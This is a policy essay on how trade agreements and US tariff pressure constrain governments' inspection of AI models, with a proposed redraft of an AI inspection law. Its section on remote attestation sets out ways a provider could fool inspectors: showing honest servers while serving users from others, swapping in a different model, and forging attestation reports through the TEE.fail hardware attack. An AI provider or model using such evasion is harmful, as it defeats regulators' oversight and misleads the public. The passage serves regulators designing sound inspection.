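Rangel and Wallach have argued that the carve-out in the USMCA's source code clause comes too late, because it helps a regulator with a particular case but not one that wants to screen algorithms before they cause harm. *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, in the progressive Canadian magazine the Monitor, warns that the clause could impede rules on AI and on the effect of social media algorithms on children. Public Citizen sees the clause as part of a lobbying campaign to block domestic regulation in advance. These critics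 are right that the clause obstructs a general duty to file code. It obstructs oversight much less if regulators can test the product itself, which for AI models usually reveals more than the code does.

The critics also point out that the carve-out gives code only to regulators and courts, so a law could not require companies to open their code to journalists, academics or trade unions as a condition of sale. But outside auditors can do useful work without the code. New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring software, and the auditors calculate how often the software selects people from different groups, which requires data about results but not code.

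Defenders of the clause emphasise that it protects companies' property. ITIF lists it among the USMCA's most important commitments because it protects intellectual property from forced disclosure. *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, from BSA, the software industry's main lobby group, treats the digital rules as part of America's economic and national security strategy. CCIA (2025) credits them with supporting American digital exports and asks the US government to preserve them in the joint review. Exports might have grown without the clause, and the industry has an obvious interest in keeping it. But its concern about secrets is reasonable, because a trade secret loses most of its value once it is public.

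Regulators sometimes fail to protect companies' secrets. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents on the Pfizer–BioNTech coronavirus vaccine, some of which later appeared online. European governments still let the agency read drug applications. Patients need someone to check the manufacturing process, so the better remedy was to protect the files. The same reasoning supports letting AI inspectors see code and weights on the provider's own machines without taking copies.

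### Checking remotely which software is running

Inspectors could also learn which software a distant server runs without seeing the software. Some modern chips make this possible through remote attestation. Before a program starts in a protected area of the chip, the hardware computes the program's fingerprint, like the log fingerprints described earlier. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. An inspector in Ottawa sends the chip a random number, the chip includes it in the signed reply, and the inspector can check that the reply is new and comes from a genuine chip.

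Companies already use the technique commercially. Nvidia's H100 supports it, as do recent server processors from Intel and AMD. Apple uses a similar system for the cloud service that runs some of its AI features. Apple publishes fingerprints of the server software, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running a published version.

For a chatbot, the provider would register the fingerprints of its weights, filters and logging software. The regulator would test that version thoroughly, and attestation would then show that a server was still running it. Since a fingerprint reveals neither code nor weights, this should not count as access to either under any of the source-code clauses.

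Attestation has important limits, however:

- It identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe. Somebody still has to test the version behind the fingerprint.
- It covers only the machine that replies. A provider could show the inspector 100 honest servers and answer users from 1,000 others, unless the users' own apps also check each server.
- The protected program has to check everything it loads later, including the weights. Otherwise, the provider could start approved software and give it a different model.
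- The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American.

Attestation is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed cheap equipment between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys and used them to forge attestation reports. Inspectors have more reason to worry about this than cloud customers, who mostly fear remote hackers, because the company under inspection controls the building. Occasional site visits would make such tampering riskier for the company, so attestation can reduce the number of visits but not replace them.

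A law that requires attestation should specify the result and let providers choose the method, because the ARTs forbid partners from making American companies use "a particular technology". It should never ask for the chips' secret keys, because the CPTPP and the USMCA restrict demands for the private keys of commercial products that use encryption.

### A redraft of Article 3

The redraft starts with checks that don't require access to code, and lets inspectors see code or weights only when those checks leave a question unanswered.

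1. A provider of an advanced model must register fingerprints of each version it serves to local users, including the filters and standing instructions, and list the countries and operators of the data centres it uses.
2. The regulator may test any registered version through an interface at any time, with the filters on or off. The provider may not record or use the regulator's questions.
3. Once a year, and after any serious incident, the provider must show that the machines serving local users run a registered version. It may use attestation or any other method that is equally reliable.
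4. The regulator may open an inspection by a written decision that names the provider, the model, the question and an end date. Inspectors may then examine settings, access records and machines, including those used for testing if the model reached outside systems. They may visit a site abroad only if the provider consents and the other country does not object.
5. If these steps do not answer the question, the inspectors may require the provider to preserve source code or weights and make them available on its own machines. They may not take copies, and they and any outside experts must keep what they learn secret.
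6. If a provider refuses, the regulator may fine it and may assume the worst about the question in dispute. It may suspend the service only if the refusal leaves a danger of serious harm that it cannot otherwise assess.

Paragraphs 1 to 3 do not require a provider to disclose code, so they should satisfy the source-code clauses of the CPTPP, the USMCA and the EU agreements. The three paragraphs allow routine inspection and continuous monitoring, and a legislature that wanted approval before release could require the tests in paragraph 2 before launch. The condition on foreign sites in paragraph 4 comes from the EU's supervision of cloud companies that serve banks.

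Paragraph 5 follows the USMCA's carve-out closely. Under the CPTPP, Canada would argue that an order to show code in one inspection is not a condition for selling the software. That argument weakens if the regulator suspends a provider for refusing to show code. A suspension under paragraph 6 should therefore rest on the danger itself, and Canada should be ready to defend it under the general exceptions.

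The ARTs leave regulators the least room to inspect. A partner could give up the right to see weights and rely on supervised testing, which would let its regulators learn most of the same things. But testing a version without its filters might still count as access to proprietary knowledge, because ordinary customers cannot use that version. A partner should seek written agreement from the United States that the carve-out covers any material a regulator needs for a specific inspection. American officials would have some reason to accept, since a regulator that can inspect a model in Oregon has less reason to demand that the provider move it.

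## How the commitments are enforced

Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, a neutral panel can settle a disagreement about an inspection. The ARTs provide no such panel, so an ART partner needs its understandings with the United States in writing. But the United States can also put pressure on a government that has not broken any commitment, and under some agreements private investors can claim damages.

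| Route | Who starts it | Must a neutral body find a breach? | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP or USMCA panel | A member government | Yes | Loss of trade benefits if the law stays |
| WTO dispute | A member government | Yes, but an appeal can block the result | The same, if the ruling takes effect |
| ART | Either government | No | Tariffs or termination |
| Section 301 | The US Trade Representative | No | Tariffs |
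| Investor claim | A foreign investor | Yes | Damages |

### Panels between governments

If Japan objected to the sample law under the CPTPP, it would first ask Canada for consultations, and after 60 days it could ask for a panel of three. The panel should finish its first report within 150 days of the last member's appointment, and its final report 30 days later. If Canada lost, it would normally have up to 15 months to change the law. Only then could Japan suspend benefits of equivalent value, and Canada could postpone the suspension for a year by paying half the value of those benefits.

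The USMCA allows 75 days for consultations and sets similar deadlines for the panel, but the winning side may suspend benefits if the dispute is not settled within 45 days of the final report.

In practice, disputes take longer than these deadlines suggest. The United States opened a USMCA case against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn in June 2023 and won in December 2024. Mexico withdrew the restrictions about two months later. New Zealand complained under the CPTPP in May 2022 about how Canada allocated its dairy import quotas. It won most of the case in September 2023, but the two governments did not settle until July 2025. An American AI company would therefore be subject to the sample law for about two years, even if its government won.

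A win may also change little when the loser is the larger economy. Mexico and Canada won a USMCA ruling against the United States on car parts that became public in January 2023, but two years later the United States still had not changed its practice. In *US – Gambling*, a WTO arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, partly by ignoring American copyrights and patents, almost five years after Antigua first complained. Antigua did not use this right, and the United States kept its ban and moved to withdraw the gambling commitment from its schedule.

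A WTO case is even less certain now. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the ruling without legal force. Several dozen members, including Canada, Japan, the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. If the United States challenged the sample law under the GATS and won, Canada could keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing, as the United States did after the steel rulings. If Japan won the same case, Canada's appeal would go to arbitration.

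No panel appears to have ruled yet on a modern free-flow or anti-localization clause, and IELP Blog still reported no litigation in this area in spring 2026. This is probably partly because the governments with the strictest localization rules, such as China, India and Russia, have not signed a clause that a panel can enforce. Companies may also get results faster in other ways. In August 2024 the United States requested USMCA consultations over Canada's tax on the revenue of large digital companies, the closest so far to a digital trade dispute under that agreement. It never asked for a panel. Canada dropped the tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

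### What became of the ARTs in 2026

Under the enforcement articles that CCIA quotes, a government that thinks the other side has broken the agreement may review the terms and act under its own law. In all ten texts, it should seek consultations first, but only "when practicable." In the agreement with Bangladesh, only the United States has this right to act. If consultations fail, the United States may bring back the tariff in Executive Order 14257 of April 2025, which first set the rate for Bangladesh at 37 percent.

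Nine of the ten agreements, all except Cambodia's, also state that nothing in them prevents a party from adding tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. A partner that keeps all its digital commitments can still face new tariffs.

The threat against Bangladesh lost its legal basis soon afterwards. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump had used for the 2025 tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. IELP Blog concluded that the government presumably could no longer bring those rates back, even where an ART expressly allows it.

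Four days later, a temporary 10 percent tariff took effect under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* notes that it applied to all countries equally, regardless of the rates that ART partners had negotiated. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in May the Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that the president had exceeded his authority with this tariff too.

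On 24 July the government moved to Section 301 of the same act and put tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on goods from 60 trading partners that, in its view, did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026), countries that had promised in an ART to ban such goods faced the lower rate, but so did Canada, the UK, India and Pakistan, which have no ART. An ART therefore lowered a partner's headline rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

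The tariff ceilings may be worth more. On 25 November the US government proposed another set of Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, citing excess factory capacity. Five of them (Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan) have concluded ARTs. Almazora reports that an American official gave an assurance that no rate would exceed the ceilings in the deals already negotiated. The tariffs still need public comment and a hearing, so they may not start until January.

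The partners reacted differently to the Supreme Court's ruling. In March Malaysia's trade minister called the country's agreement "no longer applicable", but neither side had given formal notice to end it, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). The minister seemed to retreat the next day. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* argues that the non-tariff provisions may have survived, because they never depended on the emergency powers. Cambodia said it would go ahead with ratification, Wester and Snedden report in an Asia Society analysis. Indonesia had more reason to hesitate, since the ruling cast doubt on tariff exemptions covering nearly a tenth of its exports to the United States. In May the law firm BLG (2026) described a strong backlash in Indonesia, and the agreement was still awaiting approval in October.

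On 17 November the United States and Thailand announced that they had substantially concluded an ART, in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026). The statement gives no tariff rates, covered products or effective date, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026).

If a partner passed the sample law today, the United States would probably retaliate more slowly than the drafters of the ARTs intended, because it could not simply restore the old tariff and would first need to investigate under Section 301. But it began collecting duties less than five months after opening the forced-labour investigation, which is much faster than any panel.

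### Section 301 and the Coupang petition

Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign law or practice and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. Companies and investors can petition for an investigation, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to open one. It must consult the foreign government, but it makes the finding itself. The statute also covers conduct that breaches no agreement if USTR considers it "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce.

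Careful drafting protects a government much less under Section 301 than before a trade panel. Even if Canada showed that its AI law passed the CPTPP's necessity test, USTR could still call the law unreasonable. The two lawsuits that Morgan Lewis describes are unlikely to help Canada. The importers argue that Congress wrote Section 301 for specific unfair practices, not for a nearly uniform tax on imports, and an investigation of a single country's AI law would be the kind of case they say the statute is for.

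The WTO also offers little protection. In 2020 a panel found that the first Section 301 tariffs on China broke WTO rules, but the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear cases, so the ruling never took effect.

On 22 January 2026, Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American shareholders of the online retailer Coupang, filed a *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, which accused South Korea of targeting the company. Coupang is listed in the United States but makes more than 90 percent of its sales in South Korea. In November 2025 it had disclosed a data breach affecting more than 33 million customer accounts, and Korean authorities had opened several investigations.

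The investors withdrew the petition on 9 March, near the end of the 45 days, and USTR never opened a case on it. MLex's *Coupang's US investors drop USTR petition, still pursue arbitration under FTA* (2026) reports that the investors cited USTR's plans for broader Section 301 investigations. On 11 March USTR opened one of these, on excess capacity, which included Korea. Korea's chief trade negotiator said it had nothing to do with Coupang, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe*. That is plausible, since the investigation covered 16 economies and concerned manufacturing.

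The pressure continued after the petition ended. In July the House Judiciary Committee accused Korea of discriminatory enforcement intended to protect Coupang's Korean rivals. In August a US senator asked USTR for a formal investigation. In the letter, published by Senator Moreno's office (2026), the senator accepted that the breach deserved investigation but called it a "pretext" for a wider campaign against American companies. Another lawmaker proposed barring foreign officials from the United States if they discriminated against American companies.

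Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won, roughly $400 million, in June, as Lee reported in *Coupang's Korean dominance* (2026). Coupang then refused to cooperate with an on-site inspection by the competition regulator, saying it had received no advance notice. On 23 September the Seoul High Court let the inspection continue, even though the dispute was complicating talks over Korea's planned $350 billion of investment in the United States, according to Lee's *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (2026).

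The Coupang dispute concerned a data breach and competition law, not a localization rule, but it is the best recent guide to what an AI regulator could expect after fining or inspecting an American company. The regulator would probably be accused of discrimination. Korea's best evidence against that charge was its record of enforcing the same rules against Korean companies, a point the lawmaker Min Byoung-dug made in an interview with Lee, *'Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination'* (2026). An AI regulator in a country without a leading developer would have no such record.

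USTR has also used Section 301 against digital rules directly. Its investigation of Brazil covers digital trade and electronic payment services, along with ethanol, deforestation and other subjects, according to USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*. By November 2026, USTR had taken action against Brazil and was inviting comments on changes.

### The annual list and the diplomats

Every spring USTR publishes the *National Trade Estimate*, a country-by-country list of foreign trade barriers. An entry has no legal effect, but it shows a government that Washington has noticed its rule and gives American negotiators an agenda. Industry supplies much of the material. CCIA, for example, asked USTR to include localization mandates. The list also changes with U.S. politics. In 2024, after the Biden administration had changed its position at the WTO, USTR dropped many entries on digital rules, and business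 groups protested.

The second Trump administration took the opposite view. In February 2025 it issued a memorandum directing officials to scrutinise foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. A year later Reuters reported that the State Department had instructed American diplomats in an internal cable to lobby against data sovereignty laws, partly because they could interfere with AI and cloud services.

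Lobbying of this kind is ordinary diplomacy, and some of the arguments are sound. A small country that requires local data storage may well end up with weaker security and higher prices. But when an American diplomat makes the argument, a ministry has to weigh the possible tariff as well as the merits, and the public rarely learns which decided the matter.

### Investor claims

Some trade and investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration without the help of its home government. The investor must show a breach of the treaty's investment rules, for example that the state seized its property or treated it arbitrarily or worse than local companies. It usually cannot sue over the free-flow or anti-localization clause, because the CPTPP and similar agreements leave the digital chapter out of investor arbitration. A tribunal can award money but normally cannot make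 the state repeal a law.

Coupang's shareholders chose this route too. When they withdrew the petition, Greenoaks and Altimeter (2026) said that their "potential action" under the US–Korea trade agreement was unaffected. If they file a claim, the hardest part may be proving their loss. Coupang's shares had fallen by about half by late September, but they started falling when the company disclosed the breach. A tribunal would have to separate the losses caused by the regulators from those caused by the breach.

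Under the sample law, the risk of an investor claim depends on the provider's nationality and on whether it has an investment in Canada. The USMCA ended American companies' right to bring investor claims against Canada after a transition period that closed in 2023. A Japanese company could bring a claim under the CPTPP, but only if it had an investment in Canada, and a provider that serves Canadians from Tokyo may have none. Article 1 would require the provider to build or rent a data centre, which would give it an investment to claim for if Canada later ordered the data centre to shut down.

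Governments often win such cases. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over tobacco warnings and ordered the company to pay much of Uruguay's legal costs. But a pending case can also delay laws in other countries. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would hold off on its own plain cigarette packaging law until the legal challenges to Australia's were resolved. It passed the law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost its investor claim against Australia.

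### The USMCA joint review

The USMCA's review schedule also puts pressure on its three member governments. They must review the agreement after six years and say whether they want to extend it. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* explains that the three must now meet every year until they agree on an extension or the agreement expires on 1 July 2036. They can confirm the extension at any time. In the meantime, all the obligations, including the data clauses, and dispute settlement continue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*.

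Before the USMCA review, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that the agreement's shortcomings included Canadian measures that restrict digital services, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USTR Won't Rubberstamp USMCA Extension, Greer Says*. He did not have to prove a breach to raise them. A yearly review lets the United States ask for changes to a Canadian AI law without filing a complaint, and any member can leave the agreement on six months' notice.

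Relations between the United States and Canada are bad enough for enforcement to matter. Canada gave up its digital tax in 2025 to keep talks going, but the talks collapsed in the summer of 2026. The United States then put a 50 percent tariff on roughly $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. Almazora reports that Washington eased the tariff in nine product categories before the November elections.

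### Whether pressure changes laws

Critics of digital trade rules argue that these rules cause regulatory chill, in which governments drop or weaken legitimate laws because they fear the consequences. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

The broadest evidence comes from *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025), which uses a database of government decisions on digital policy to compare the eight months before the February 2025 memorandum with the eight months after it. New restrictions on data flows fell by roughly a quarter, and new localization rules and conditions on transfers fell by similar amounts. Total entries in the database fell by only 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328, so a general slowdown in digital policy does not fully explain the drop. Binding laws and enforcement fell more than guidance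 did.

The fall is consistent with the chill argument, but Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused it, and the comparison cannot show that it did. The two periods cover different seasons, major statutes and minor notices count equally, and researchers may add recent decisions late. Some countries had also finished writing their data laws by then.

The UK case concerns AI most directly. The government reportedly delayed its AI law to align with the United States, but ministers had other problems with the bill, including a bitter argument over copyright, so American pressure may have been only part of the reason. The tax cases are stronger evidence of such pressure, because Canada openly dropped its digital tax to resume negotiations.

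Several governments have softened localization rules, usually for mixed reasons:

- A 2018 draft of India's data protection law would have required companies to keep a copy of personal data in India. American officials and companies objected, and so did Indian start-ups that relied on foreign cloud services. The 2023 act left the requirement out, though the government kept the power to restrict transfers.
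- In 2019 Indonesia replaced a rule that made many online services keep a data centre in the country, and allowed most private companies to store data abroad. American officials had complained about the old rule for years, but local businesses also wanted cheaper storage.
- Korea, which had twice refused to let Google export detailed map data, promised in its 2025 deal with the United States to facilitate transfers of location data.

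Other governments have resisted the same pressure. India's central bank kept its payment-data rule while the government gave way on general data storage. The central bank wanted particular records from companies it supervised, whereas the general rule applied to everyone and its main benefit was harder to explain. The EU reportedly delayed fines against Google, Apple and Meta because of trade tensions, then imposed all three, totaling €3.65 billion. It also began enforcing the AI Act against the largest developers in August 2026. Korea brought its AI law into force in January 2026, during tariff talks, although it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

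Judging by these cases, pressure works best on taxes and pending bills, and less well on an established regulator enforcing a general law. Size helps the EU resist, but it doesn't explain Korea's resistance, since Korea depends heavily on the American market and military alliance. Governments that resisted could usually point to a specific harm, such as a data breach, and to a regulator legally obliged to act.

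Softening a law sometimes does little harm. India's draft would have made thousands of companies pay for local copies that few officials would ever have opened, so supervisors lost little when it was dropped. The UK's delay could do much more harm if it leaves nobody with the power to test advanced models. Critics who count every withdrawn measure as regulatory chill and industry groups that count every one as a barrier removed both fail to ask whether the measure would have worked.

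Legislators could make the effect easier to see by requiring trade ministries to publish their advice on AI bills, including any objections from foreign governments. A parliament that softened a hosting rule would then know whether it was responding to a tariff threat or to a legal argument, which better drafting can often resolve.
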